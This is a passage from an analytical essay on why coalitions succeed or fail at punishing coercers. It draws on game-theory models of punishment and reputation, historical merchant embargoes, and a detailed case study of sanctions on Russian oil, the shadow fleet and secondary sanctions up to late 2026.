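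*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compared this arrangement, called pool punishment, with peer punishment, in which individuals fine offenders afterwards. A fund has to collect money before any offence, which makes it more expensive but also shows who has not paid even when everyone is obeying the main rule. With peer punishment, someone who would never punish looks like everyone else until an offence occurs, which is why the norm can drift in Axelrod's game. Pool punishment did better than peer punishment if it also fined non-payers, and worse if non-payers could not be fined. Sigmund noted in a lecture that both arise only where people can choose not to join the project, which victims of coercion may be unable to do.

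In *Indirect Reciprocity Can Stabilize Cooperation Without the Second-Order Free Rider Problem* (2004), Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd model groups that first undertake a joint project and then spend a long time helping whichever member is in need. Members who did not contribute to the project lose their good standing, and others may refuse to help them without losing their own. Helping takes resources, so those who refuse are better off and have no reason to leave the punishing to others. This does not work for trade, because a government that stops buying an aggressor's oil gives up a bargain. A norm against coercion can therefore rely on loss of standing to withhold aid, loans on easy terms or military protection, but an embargo will be much harder to sustain.

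Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles considered coordinated punishment in 2010. The blogger Dienekes (2010) illustrates the idea with a sheriff's posse. One person who goes after a gang of criminals will probably die, but a large posse is more likely to succeed, and each rider in it faces less danger.

Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a model by Boyd and colleagues in which group members signal that they are willing to punish and act only if enough others signal too. The cost to each of n punishers is k/nᵃ, where k is the cost of punishing alone and a sets how quickly the cost falls as more people punish. If k is 10 and a is 2, the cost is 10 for a lone punisher, 2.5 for each of two, and 0.4 for each of five. The total cost also falls, from 10 for one punisher to 2 for five. In the model, such punishers could spread even when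 initially rare, because they bore little cost when there were too few of them to act. The model suits raids and blockades better than boycotts, whose cost to each country depends mainly on how much it used to trade with the target.

### The judge who sold information

Outsiders can shun a cheat only if they know about the cheating, and finding out costs money. A trader who checks a stranger's record, or a victim who reports a fraud, also helps people who contributed nothing. Milgrom and colleagues studied this problem in a model inspired by the Champagne fairs, which were trade fairs in twelfth- and thirteenth-century France. In the model, traders never meet the same partner twice, so without some institution, nobody knows how a partner has behaved before, and everyone cheats.

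The institution is a judge, the "law merchant", who keeps records but cannot force anyone to pay. Each meeting has five steps:

1. Each trader may pay the judge to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. They trade, and each is honest or cheats.
3. A trader who has been honest with a cheat may complain, at some expense, but only if that trader paid for the enquiry.
4. The judge orders the cheat to pay damages.
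5. If the cheat refuses, the judge records the unpaid judgment.

A trader who does not check a partner's record for unpaid judgments loses the right to complain, so the partner can cheat without consequence. Traders therefore check records to protect themselves, and nobody has to punish those who do not. Traders refuse to deal with a partner who has an unpaid judgment because they expect that partner to cheat.

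In one of the paper's numerical examples, honest trade earns each side 1 and cheating an honest partner earns 7. An enquiry costs a third of the profit from honest trade, a complaint costs 3, and half of any payment is lost in the transfer. The cheat pays 6, which cancels the gain from cheating, and the victim receives 3, just enough to cover the complaint. A cheat who refuses to pay can no longer trade honestly with anyone. If each future deal is worth 0.9 as much as the one before it, that lost trade is worth (2/3) × 0.9/0.1, which is also 6. The threat of exclusion is just strong enough to make the cheat pay, and the system would fail if future trade were worth any less.

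Historians dispute the model's account of the Champagne fairs. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, conclude that public institutions, not private ones, enforced contracts there. A post on Naked Capitalism (2015) describes a public court dedicated to the fairs and denies that they had private judges. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, notes doubts about whether a distinct merchant code existed. Milgrom and colleagues allowed that the judge might be a local official, but they also wrote that merchants developed their law without state enforcement of contracts. The fairs are therefore poor evidence that a community can enforce contracts without a state, though the model still shows how records could make boycotts worth joining.

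The judge can also coerce an honest trader by threatening to damage the trader's record unless he receives a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues showed that the system could survive some such threats but did not try to cover them all. A bad record means little to a ransomware gang, which has no honest trade to lose, but the gang needs victims to believe that it will keep its promises after they pay.

### Do people punish bystanders?

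Toko Kiyonari and Pat Barclay tested the metanorm in *Cooperation in social dilemmas* (2008). In three experiments, participants played a cooperative game and could punish and reward one another. They supported people who had rewarded cooperators, either by rewarding them or by punishing those who had not. But they neither rewarded people who had punished free-riders nor punished people who had failed to, and they did not think better of punishers than of non-punishers. Axelrod's players, by contrast, punish non-punishers as readily as they punish defectors.

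*Collective Sanction Enforcement* (Kamei, Sharma and Walker, 2025) found a different result with outside observers. Two players in Britain or India chose whether to cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma, and one or several observers could pay to punish them. In some versions the observers could then punish one another. Everyone played once and anonymously, so nobody could build a reputation.

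British observers punished defectors less often and less severely when other observers were present, as second-order free-riding predicts, but several observers together still punished more than one did alone. When observers could punish one another, they severely punished those who let a defector off and those who punished without justification. This encouraged observers to punish defectors and made it worthwhile for a player to cooperate with a partner who cooperated. In India, observers punished less overall, and the presence of others made no detectable difference. They also punished peers who let a defector off, but defecting remained more profitable than cooperating.

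Differences in design may explain part of the disagreement. Kiyonari and Barclay's participants belonged to the group whose cooperation was at stake and could use rewards, which they preferred to punishment. Kamei and colleagues' observers were uninvolved and could only punish. Kamei and colleagues also considered the theory that people punish because they dislike inequality. It predicts that observers won't punish one another, because that would widen the gaps between them. The British results fit better with a wish to follow the prevailing norm. If so, metanorms will work where people already expect one another to punish, but will be weakest in the communities that most need them.

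### Governments that condemn and go no further

On 2 March 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Fewer than 50 governments imposed sanctions. Most of the others had publicly agreed that Russia had broken the norm, but left the cost of enforcing it to others. Kamei and colleagues suggest that a country that fails to punish a broken agreement may face diplomatic isolation, but governments that only condemned the invasion have seldom faced anything that severe.

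Governments that fail to punish a violator are hard to punish themselves, partly because international rules rarely say what each outsider must do. In 1921 the Assembly of the League of Nations resolved that each member should decide for itself whether another had broken the Covenant. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an ally has to take "such action as it deems necessary". Such wording makes it easier for governments to sign, but a member that does little can say that it has met its obligation, so the others have no clear breach to punish.

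Governments have gone further in pooling money than in pooling troops. The UN has a working penalty for members that do not pay their dues. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly. Under Article 43, members were to make troops available to the Security Council by special agreement, but no government has ever concluded one.

A penalty for condemning without sanctioning could also backfire. If a vote to condemn carried a duty to impose sanctions, some governments would abstain to avoid the expense. The community would then lose the public agreement on who was the aggressor, which serves a similar purpose to the judge's records. Some governments also have better excuses than others for doing nothing. A poor country that buys most of its grain or fuel from the aggressor might suffer more from an embargo than the aggressor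 would, and outsiders cannot always tell whether a government held back because of hardship or indifference.

Compensation avoids some of these difficulties, and it fits Kiyonari and Barclay's finding that people prefer to support cooperation with rewards. Article 50 of the Charter lets a state consult the Security Council if carrying out the Council's measures causes it special economic problems. During the embargo on Iraq in 1990–91, 21 states did so, and donors gave large sums to Jordan, Turkey and Egypt. But each donor would still prefer that another pay.

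A pledge that takes effect only when enough governments join can work without fines or compensation. Many treaties have such a threshold. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, could not enter into force until 55 states had ratified it. Suppose the coercer's eight neighbours agree to punish only if at least six of them sign. A state that sees five signatures knows that its own will trigger six penalties. It gains 0.6 and loses 0.3 by signing, so it signs. S is then 3, and the coercer needs a 0.53 chance of concession.

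The last two neighbours still do better by staying out, since each gets 0.6 without contributing and would get only 0.4 by joining. Requiring all eight signatures would remove that option and raise S to 4. But then the coercer would need to win over only one of the eight to prevent any punishment.

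## Sanctions and the countries that keep trading

A country that stays out of a boycott avoids the expense of taking part and can also profit from the others' enforcement. It can buy the target's oil at a discount and sell it machine tools at a premium because other countries have stopped doing so. Leakage is the part of a sanction's effect that is lost because outsiders keep dealing with the target. Second-order free-riding doesn't always weaken the penalty in this way, since a country that never traded with the aggressor can decline to join an embargo without making it less effective.

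### The arithmetic of a leaky embargo

Suppose a complete embargo would cost the target 100. Outsiders replace 70 per cent of the lost trade, but on terms 15 per cent worse for the target. The target then loses the 30 that nobody replaces and 15 per cent of the other 70, or 10.5. Its total loss is 40.5, too little to deter it from seizing territory worth 50.

If outsiders replace a share r of the trade at a discount d, the target loses

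100 × [(1 − r) + rd].

| Share replaced (r) | Discount (d) | Target's loss | Does it deter a seizure worth 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 100 | Yes |
| 40% | 25% | 70 | Yes |
| 70% | 30% | 51 | Barely |
| 70% | 15% | 40.5 | No |
| 100% | 24% | 24 | No |

With a discount of 15 per cent, the embargo stops deterring this seizure once outsiders replace more than about 59 per cent of the trade. If they replace 70 per cent, the discount has to exceed about 29 per cent for the embargo to deter it. A coalition can therefore try to stop outsiders from trading, or make the trade risky enough that they demand better terms.

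The outsiders gain much less than the target saves. If seven equal buyers share the total discount of 10.5, each gains 1.5 and spares the target a loss of 8.5. The coalition could in principle pay each of them 2 not to trade. But a country paid not to trade has a reason to threaten to trade, and others may copy it.

### Why coalitions come apart

In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Lisa Martin found that governments were more likely to join sanctions when the leading country accepted heavy losses of its own, which made its resolve believable, and when an international institution had called for the sanctions. For example, the European Community banned imports from Argentina in 1982 after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands. Britain's partners had little quarrel with Argentina, but they were also bargaining with Britain over farm prices and the Community's budget,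 and refusing to help could have hurt them in those talks. Even so, Italy and Ireland dropped out after a month.

Martin also described cooperation as contagious, because each country that joins makes joining more attractive to the rest. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, pointed out that defection spreads too. In January 1980 President Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union, which had just invaded Afghanistan. Eight days later the other main exporters promised to limit their own sales and not to exploit the embargo. Within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 per cent more than the market price, and Argentina withdrew its promise. Australia and then Canada sold more too. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year, and President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

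Drezner wanted to explain why studies kept finding that sanctions by many countries worked no better than sanctions by one, and sometimes worse. Of 110 episodes from 1914 to 1990, 61 attracted no cooperation and only 10 attracted a great deal. In those 10, the sanctioning countries accounted for 56 per cent of the target's trade on average, compared with 18 per cent for countries that acted alone, so the larger coalitions had more trade to withhold.

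More cooperation went with larger concessions when an international organisation, such as the UN, supported the sanctions, but with significantly smaller ones when none did. Drezner argues that a target facing an improvised coalition waits because it expects the coalition to collapse, whereas a target facing a single country has no coalition to outlast. Smuggling seems to matter less, because the target's losses rose with the size of the coalition even when no organisation was monitoring trade. That would be surprising if most members were only pretending to take part.

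This evidence has weaknesses. Few episodes attracted much cooperation, and organisations supported only 24 of them. Governments might also recruit allies mainly against stubborn targets, which would make coalitions look ineffective. Drezner checked for this and found that cooperation was no more common in territorial disputes or between old enemies, but he conceded that nobody can observe a target's resolve directly.

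According to Drezner, organisations hold coalitions together mostly by reassuring members that the others will stay and compensating those that waver. Punishing a member after it leaves is less promising, because carrying out the threat would only add to the coalition's own losses, as it would for a coercer whose target has refused.

### Which states break sanctions

Bryan Early studied more than 60 years of American sanctions and concluded in *Busted Sanctions* (2015) that third-party "spoilers" were the main reason they failed. His essay summarising the argument, *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Cato Unbound, 2014), distinguishes countries that help the target through trade from those that help through aid. Countries that trade with the target want profit, and the United Arab Emirates, an American partner, became a hub for goods bound for Iran. Countries that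 give aid want to frustrate the sanctioning country, as the Soviet Union did when it supported Cuba at great expense.

*Chapter 6 Sanctions Enforcement*, an online book chapter, quotes Early's view that large, democratic and commercially competitive American allies, such as Britain, Canada and Japan, were the most likely to break sanctions through trade. Allies cooperate when it costs them little, but when it is expensive they keep trading and rely on the alliance to protect them from punishment. Allies may therefore undermine a sanctions coalition more than its enemies do, since enemies are expected to break sanctions and have less access to the goods.

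The Global Sanctions Data Base, compiled by economists including Gabriel Felbermayr and Yoto Yotov, listed 729 sanctions imposed between 1950 and 2016 in its first release, in 2020. A later release lists more than 1,500 up to 2023. The compilers record each sanction's type, aim and outcome, and judge the outcome largely from official statements. They estimate the effect on trade with a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries will trade from their size, their distance apart and their ties to everyone else. Complete bans reduced trade between the two countries the most, and partial bans reduced it much less. The share of sanctions that achieved their aims rose until about 1995 and then fell.

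Leakage could explain the fall, since targets now have more places to buy and sell, but so could more ambitious demands. A large drop in trade between a sanctioning country and its target does not prove that the target suffered, because the goods may have gone elsewhere.

### Russian oil and the price cap

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led to the largest test of sanctions in decades. Oil was the hardest part because a complete embargo would have raised prices for everyone, including the governments that imposed it. The G7, the EU and Australia therefore stopped buying most Russian oil but tried to keep it flowing to other countries at a low price. From December 2022, their companies could ship or insure Russian crude only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. In the formula's terms, the coalition accepted that r would be close to 100 per cent and tried to raise d.

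Russia and its trading partners responded by assembling a "shadow fleet" of old tankers with obscure owners and little or no Western insurance. In August 2026, tankers already under sanctions carried 52 per cent of Russia's seaborne oil, and 45 shadow vessels were flying false flags at the end of the month, according to *August 2026 monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden and Levi, 2026), published by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a Finnish think tank. Ships that lose one registration are registered elsewhere, and Equatorial Guinea has overtaken Oman as the fleet's third-largest flag, according to the *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) from KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv.

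The EU and Britain have since lowered their cap to $44.10. In August, Russia's main export grade, Urals, sold for $69.90 on average, $22 (24 per cent) less than Brent, the international benchmark. If every cargo had sold at the cap, the discount would have been about 52 per cent. Tankers owned or insured in the coalition's own countries still carried 34 per cent of Russia's crude that month. With the average price almost $26 above the cap, it seems unlikely that all of those cargoes complied.

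Between December 2022 and August 2026, China bought half of Russia's crude exports, and India, which had bought very little Russian crude before the war, bought 37 per cent. Turkey, a NATO member, was the largest buyer of refined products, and the EU itself bought 49 per cent of Russia's liquefied natural gas. Turkey's behaviour fits Early's account of allies well. China, America's main rival, fits Early's account less well because it has acted more like a trader than a donor. Russia has discounted oil to sell, so it needs customers more than aid.

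Russian oil can also reach sanctioning countries as refined products. In August, refineries in India, Turkey, Brunei and Georgia that use Russian crude sold €510 million of products to these countries. Wickenden and Levi estimate that €189 million of this came from Russian oil. The EU banned products made from Russian crude in January 2026, but 20 shipments from these refineries reached its ports in August.

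### What leakage left standing

Russia sells as much crude as it did before the invasion, but at a discount. Free Malaysia Today's *Despite 2025 drop, Russian oil exports still exceed pre-war levels, report shows* (2026) reports CREA's finding that export volumes in the fourth year of the war were 6 per cent above the pre-invasion level, while discounts had pushed oil revenues below it. If the August discount of $22 a barrel applied to all of the roughly 5.4 million barrels a day that Russia ships, it would lose about $43 billion a year. This is an upper limit, since not all Russian oil sells at the Urals discount, and Urals would sell for a little less than Brent even without sanctions.

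Sanctions on particular companies have also widened the discount. In October 2025 the United States sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies. The next month Russia's average export price was $47.10 a barrel while the global price was $63.60, and Russia's earnings fell from $12.9 billion to $11.0 billion, according to *Russia Chartbook* (Hilgenstock, Pavytska and Talalaievskyi, 2025). The economist Janis Kluge predicted in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Double whammy* (2025) that the lost volume would soon return to the market, but that the companies would have to find new partners and enlarge an expensive shadow fleet. Buyers worry about being sanctioned too. After the announcement, an S&P Global analysis quoted a shipbroker who thought unsanctioned tankers might cost 30 per cent more to hire.

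KSE Institute put Russia's oil revenue at $189 billion in 2024, projected $156 billion for 2025 and forecast $106 billion for 2026. The war with Iran, which began in February and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, invalidated the 2026 forecast. CREA estimates that higher energy prices gave Russia an extra €31 billion in the following six months. Revenue from all fossil fuels reached €754 million a day in October, the highest since December 2022 (Wickenden, 2026, *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*). The International Energy Agency found that revenue from oil alone was the highest since May (Bloomberg, 2026, *Russia Oil Revenues Hit Five-Month High on Crude Rally, IEA Says*).

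The discount still shrinks Russia's windfall when oil prices are high. But a government deciding whether to stop a war looks at what it can afford, and a jump in oil prices can make up for most of the revenue that sanctions take away.

Russia has redirected much less of its natural gas to other buyers, because pipelines have fixed destinations. Gazprom, the state gas company, piped roughly 150 billion cubic metres to Europe in 2021 and less than 20 billion in 2025. Sanctions caused only part of this drop, since Russia itself cut off several customers in 2022 and explosions wrecked most of the Nord Stream pipelines that September.

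Russia also lost imports and replaced some of them. In *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2023), Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and Alexander Plekhanov found that Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose sharply after the invasion, especially of goods under sanctions. The increase was small compared with the fall in direct exports to Russia. China replaced far more, but at higher prices. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese exporters charged Russia about 87 per cent more for export-controlled goods in 2024 than in 2021, while prices for other customers rose about 9 per cent. A factory that waits months for parts and pays nearly double for them produces fewer missiles.

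The effect on the whole economy is harder to measure. In December 2023 the US Treasury's chief sanctions economist said that Russia's economy was over 5 per cent smaller than forecasters had expected before the invasion. That gap includes the effects of the war itself, which took workers into the army but boosted the economy through weapons spending. Russia's economy grew by about 4 per cent in both 2023 and 2024. The EU has also indefinitely immobilised about €210 billion of Russian state assets, according to KSE Institute's *Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (2026). Until December 2025 the freeze needed unanimous renewal every six months, so a single member could have released the money. By removing that deadline, the EU bound itself much as a coercer does, and gave Russia less reason to wait for a member to block renewal.

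### Exceptions that the sanctioners made

The coalition has loosened its own rules when they became expensive. The United States suspended sanctions on Russian oil already at sea for 30 days in March 2026, then again in April and May (S&P Global, *US lets Russian oil sanctions waiver expire amid Iran deal*, 2026). The April waiver came days after the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had ruled it out (AP, *US extends waiver on Russian oil sanctions to ease Iran war shortages*, 2026). President Trump explained that "obviously we're not looking to impede the oil" (The Moscow Times, *White House Allows Russian Oil Sanctions Waiver to Expire for Third Time*, 2026). Russia's crude exports rose from 4.9 million barrels a day in February to 6 million by May. The third waiver lapsed on 17 June. Washington has also extended licences for certain dealings with Lukoil until April 2027 (Lester and O'Kane,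 *US extends Lukoil general licenses until April 2027*, 2026).

In May, Britain exempted diesel and jet fuel refined from Russian crude until January 2027. The EU will ban imports of Russian LNG that month, but has given the Greek shipping company Dynagas an exemption to carry up to 7.4 million tonnes of it to other countries. According to CREA's *July 2026 monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026), this is about four times as much as EU ships carried to those countries in 2025.

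The EU has nevertheless kept adding sanctions, as Drezner's argument about institutions would predict. It adopted its 21st package in July, and on 23 November the European Commission proposed another, with targets including banks, cryptocurrency, refineries and the shadow fleet, according to Euronews' *EU goes after Russia's banks, soldiers and athletes in new sanctions* (2026). But each package needs every member's consent, so even if the EU keeps members from abandoning the sanctions, they can still weaken them by demanding concessions. Jozwiak, in *EU's 'Swiss Cheese' Russian Sanctions Package Exposes Persistent Divisions*, describes how members stripped back the July package in disputes over Russian fish, travel visas and the price cap.

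### Putting pressure on outsiders

Secondary sanctions penalise outsiders for dealing with the target. They are a legally enforced metanorm, and they work best when an outsider needs the sanctioning country more than it needs the target. In December 2023 the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Within weeks, Chinese and Turkish banks began delaying or refusing Russian payments. A bank will not risk its access to dollars for a small commission, so the United States did not often need to carry out its threat.

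The EU has preferred to list individual firms. Its 20th package named 16 suppliers of military or dual-use goods based in China, the United Arab Emirates, Uzbekistan, Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). It also restricted exports to 60 more companies, some of them outside Russia. Listing a company is precise, but its owners can register another within days. Officials then have to find the new one, prove what it is doing and get 27 governments to agree to list it.

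The EU therefore created an anti-circumvention tool in 2023 that can stop exports of a product to a whole country. It first used the tool in 2026, when it banned the sale of computer-controlled machine tools and radios to any Kyrgyz buyer after trade data showed a surge in re-exports to Russia. Traders can't evade this ban by setting up a new shell company, but it also stops honest Kyrgyz workshops from buying European lathes. The traders may also move to another country, and if the EU takes three years to respond each time, they'll have little to fear.

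EEAS's *21st package of sanctions* extended the same approach to refineries, announcing a ban on transactions with one at Kulevi in Georgia that would take effect after six months. The port had said it would stop accepting Russian oil by August or September, yet all the crude it imported in August was Russian. The package also lets the EU ban dealings with every cryptocurrency provider in a country that helps Russia evade sanctions.

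These measures have side effects that could weaken later sanctions. Banks often refuse lawful business too, because checking each payment costs more than the business is worth. Russia has built its own payment-messaging system and turned to cryptocurrencies, including a rouble-backed token that trades in Kyrgyzstan. The coalition cannot reach traders who have moved to these channels with future threats. Coastal states may also have to pay to clean up spills if an ageing tanker in the shadow fleet has no reliable insurer.

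### Do secondary sanctions coerce outsiders?

A government that tells an outsider to stop buying Russian oil or lose access to its banks makes a demand and threatens harm. The outsider has attacked nobody. Because Russia can veto any embargo in the Security Council, countries such as India have no UN obligation to stop buying. European governments once objected to such threats themselves. In 1996 the United States passed laws that penalised foreign companies for investing in Iran, Libya and Cuba, and the EU responded with a statute forbidding European firms to comply with them.

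Whether the complaint succeeds depends partly on what the sanctioning government takes away. Under the moral baseline discussed earlier, refusing to trade with a firm is no threat if the firm has no right to the trade. The ban on dealing with the Kulevi refinery binds only European companies, so it resembles a boycott. Prosecuting a foreigner for a sale between two other countries is much closer to a threat, since a state would normally have no say over that sale. The line is blurred in practice, because a bank that loses access to dollars may fail even if dollar clearing is a favour that America is free to withdraw. A trade treaty may also give the outsider a right to the business that the sanctions stop.

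A sanction is also easier to defend when its only aim is to stop a country from helping an aggressor, for example by re-exporting missile parts. It is harder to defend when the enforcing government uses it to win something for itself, or applies it only to countries it can safely offend. In August 2025 the United States added a 25 per cent tariff to Indian goods because India bought Russian oil, and later dropped it as part of a wider trade deal. China, which bought more, never faced that tariff. India's purchases of Russian fossil fuels reached a record €6.4 billion in October 2026, according to The Hitavada's *India’s Russian oil imports touch record EURO 6.4 bn in October* (2026), while China's were €10.7 billion.

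## When the bully is stronger than the coalition

Enforcers often go easy on powerful offenders, as the United States did when it penalised India but not China for buying Russian oil. Powerful offenders are also the most able to coerce others.

Most coercers are stronger than the target they pick. If several of the target's neighbours are together stronger than the coercer, they only have to agree to act. Often, though, the coalition that forms is too weak because some of the others stay neutral or side with the coercer, even though all of them combined would be stronger. A coercer that is stronger than everyone else combined can ignore even a perfectly loyal coalition.

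A coalition's usual weapon is outcasting, so armies matter less than whether the coercer needs the others' trade and loans more than it wants what it is demanding. In November 1956 Britain, a nuclear power, landed troops in Egypt alongside France to regain control of the Suez Canal. The United States did not fight them. The pound was falling and Britain needed a loan from the International Monetary Fund. The Eisenhower administration would not support one until Britain agreed to leave. The last British troops left in December.

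Military strength still matters indirectly. A country with a strong army may seize what its neighbours refuse to sell, and its neighbours may agree to sell because they fear that army.

### What it costs to break a coalition

Suppose a demand is worth 12 to a coercer with five trading partners, each of which can withhold dealings worth 4 to it. If one partner withholds its dealings, the coercer loses 4 and still comes out ahead. If all five do, it loses 20, which is more than the demand is worth. But if it can pay partners 1 each to keep trading and buys off three, it loses 8 in dealings with the other two and 3 in payments. That total of 11 is less than the 12 it gains from the demand.

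| Partners bought off | Dealings lost | Payments | Net result of the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | −8 |
| 1 | 16 | 1 | −5 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 7 |

Each payment of 1 saves the coercer 4, so it will pay off as many partners as it can. The coalition therefore needs at least three partners who will refuse payment. Partners may accept small payments because they lose money by withholding trade, while the coercer's demand falls on somebody else.

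A coalition can raise the price of buying off its members by punishing those who accept payment. If each of them would lose 1.5 by being excluded from the coalition's own trade, the coercer would have to pay each one 2.5 instead of 1. Buying off all five would then cost 12.5, which would be unprofitable, as would buying off fewer.

The coercer can also make its offers conditional, a tactic Ernesto Dal Bó analysed in *Bribing Voters* (2007). Suppose that each partner would eventually lose 2 if the demand succeeded, and would lose 1 by withholding trade in vain. The coercer promises each partner 3 if its acceptance is decisive and 0.1 if it is not. A partner whose choice is decisive gains 3 and loses 2, so it accepts. Any other partner cannot change the outcome, so it takes the 0.1. All five therefore accept, so none is decisive, and the coercer pays a total of 0.5 for a demand worth 12.

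The offer works only if the partners trust the coercer to pay the 3, and they may not trust a known extortionist. The partners can also protect themselves by agreeing beforehand on a penalty of more than 1.1 for anyone who accepts.

### Merchants who embargoed rulers

Medieval merchants trading abroad had no army nearby to protect their goods from a ruler's soldiers. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) used a model to explain how merchant guilds could still restrain the ruler. Avner Greif restated it in the book chapter *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*.

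In the model, the loss of a cheated merchant's future trade is too small to restrain a ruler when the market is busy. Suppose 1,000 foreign merchants do trade worth a total of 1,000 a year in a town. The ruler takes 10 per cent in tax and spends 4 per cent on protecting the merchants, which leaves 60. When n merchants leave, the others take over most of their business, and total trade falls by only n²/1,000. The ruler values each future year at 0.9 of the one before, so a loss of 1 in every future year counts as 9 today.

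If the ruler stops protecting one merchant, the saving is 0.04. The future loss depends on who stays away:

- If only the victim does, the ruler loses about 0.0005.
- If four friends join the victim, the ruler loses about 0.0135.
- If all 1,000 merchants do, the ruler loses 540.

Cheating a single merchant therefore pays unless the others respond together. In general, if c is the cost of protection, τ the tax rate, and γ the present value of receiving 1 in every future year, the threat of a complete embargo deters cheating when

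c ≤ γ(τ − c).

Here 0.04 is far below 9 × 0.06 = 0.54.

Announcing an embargo is not enough, however. As merchants leave, each one who remains becomes more valuable to the ruler, who then has more reason to treat that merchant well. In the example, about 960 merchants could ignore the embargo and safely trust the ruler, and trade would fall only from 1,000 to about 998. Greif concluded that guilds needed a way to punish their own members. Many had one, because a guild often controlled retail trade in its home town and could expel a merchant who defied an embargo.

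The German merchants in Bruges took decades to gain that hold. In 1280 they and most other foreign merchants moved their business to nearby Aardenburg in protest at ill-treatment. Bruges agreed to new terms two years later. It then kept its promises to the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but broke those to the Germans, whose association in Bruges, the Kontor, could not punish merchants in their home towns.

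In 1284, after Norwegians plundered a German ship, a group of German towns stopped sending grain and other food to Norway. Bremen refused to take part, so the others shut its merchants out of every German Kontor (trading post abroad). From 1307 to 1309 the Germans embargoed Bruges without help from other foreigners, and this time Bruges kept its word for decades. When the Hansa, the league of German trading towns, imposed another embargo in 1358, it threatened to permanently exclude any member that disobeyed. Bruges offered privileges to Kampen, which was not a member, and to Cologne, which was. Kampen accepted, but Cologne refused, and Bruges settled in 1360.

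These episodes fit the model well, but Greif chose them to illustrate it, and they involve only a few towns. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2012) also dispute the part about discipline, arguing in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* that guilds had to be able to restrict their membership but needed no internal enforcement.

Ogilvie (2014) raises a more basic objection in *The Economics of Guilds*, arguing that guilds mainly helped members and political elites take a larger share of wealth from everybody else, rather than protecting anyone. Greif replies that monopoly alone cannot explain why rulers helped foreign merchants to organise, or why trade often grew afterwards. For example, Genoa's trade with North Africa had never exceeded 500 lire a year before a security agreement in 1161. It then rose to 1,057, although the agreement cut customs duties only slightly.

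Both accounts can be true of the same guild at different times. Greif concedes that the Hansa, once secure, crushed competing merchants whether or not they were more efficient. Its embargo of Norway caused a famine, according to a medieval chronicler, and forced the Norwegians to make amends for an attack on one ship. A coalition that powerful could also have made demands it had no right to make.

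### Foragers, subjects and would-be masters

Small nomadic bands have no government, yet their members usually live as political equals. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993) attributed this to members deliberately acting together to dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy. Followers can remove an overbearing leader, and in extreme cases the group kills the offender. The !Kung of southern Africa have executed "extremely aggressive men", and the Yaruro of South America killed a chief for making private deals with outsiders.

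Boehm noted that an entire community can readily overpower a bully if he has no bodyguards or loyal police. Bodyguards are partners he has bought off, and a few may be enough to protect him if everyone else is afraid to act first. In bands that feud, a bully's relatives may avenge him, but his own clan can kill him without starting a feud.

In a later paper, *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic*, Boehm argued that a band must be unanimous before it punishes a dangerous member. If a bare majority acts and his supporters defend him, the fight may do more harm than he did. Boehm also proposed that hunting weapons made such coalitions possible, because a spear lets a weak man kill a strong one at a distance. Physical strength then mattered less, so no man was stronger than everyone else together.

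The account of human origins is a hypothesis based on living foragers and apes. The evidence for the killings comes from reports by many ethnographers. It shows that bands sometimes remove bullies, but not how often bullies get their way.

A ruler with soldiers is harder to remove, and can choose which subjects to mistreat. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats restraining such a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens. Suppose a ruler takes 3 from one group of subjects and gives 1 of it to another, and only joint resistance would stop this. Each group would lose 1 by resisting. The favoured group is 2 better off if it does not resist, so it joins the resistance only if it expects to need the other group's help later and values that help at more than 2.

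Weingast's historical case was England in the 1680s. The Tories tolerated the Crown's attacks on their Whig rivals until James II turned against the Tories too. The two parties then united, and after James fled in 1688 they wrote down which royal acts they would both treat as violations. A written list helps because subjects who disagree about what counts as a violation cannot resist together. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) develops the related idea that a legal order can depend on many people punishing together, if an institution tells them all which conduct is wrong.

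### Vetoes and shares of the spoils

The UN Security Council is the nearest thing governments have to such an institution, but under Article 27 of the Charter any of its five permanent members can block a substantive decision. A permanent member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends how to settle it, but can still veto enforcement measures against itself. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, 11 of the 15 members voted for a resolution deploring the invasion, and Russia vetoed it.

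The great powers insisted on the veto in 1945. It served their interests, but there was also a case for it, since forcing one of them to submit could have meant another world war. The veto does not stop other states from acting outside the Council. Britain and France vetoed resolutions over Suez in 1956, but the pressure on the pound still worked. Without a Council decision, however, no state has a Charter duty to join an embargo. A coalition against a permanent member also lacks the kind of backing that, in Drezner's data, distinguished successful coalitions from those that fell apart.

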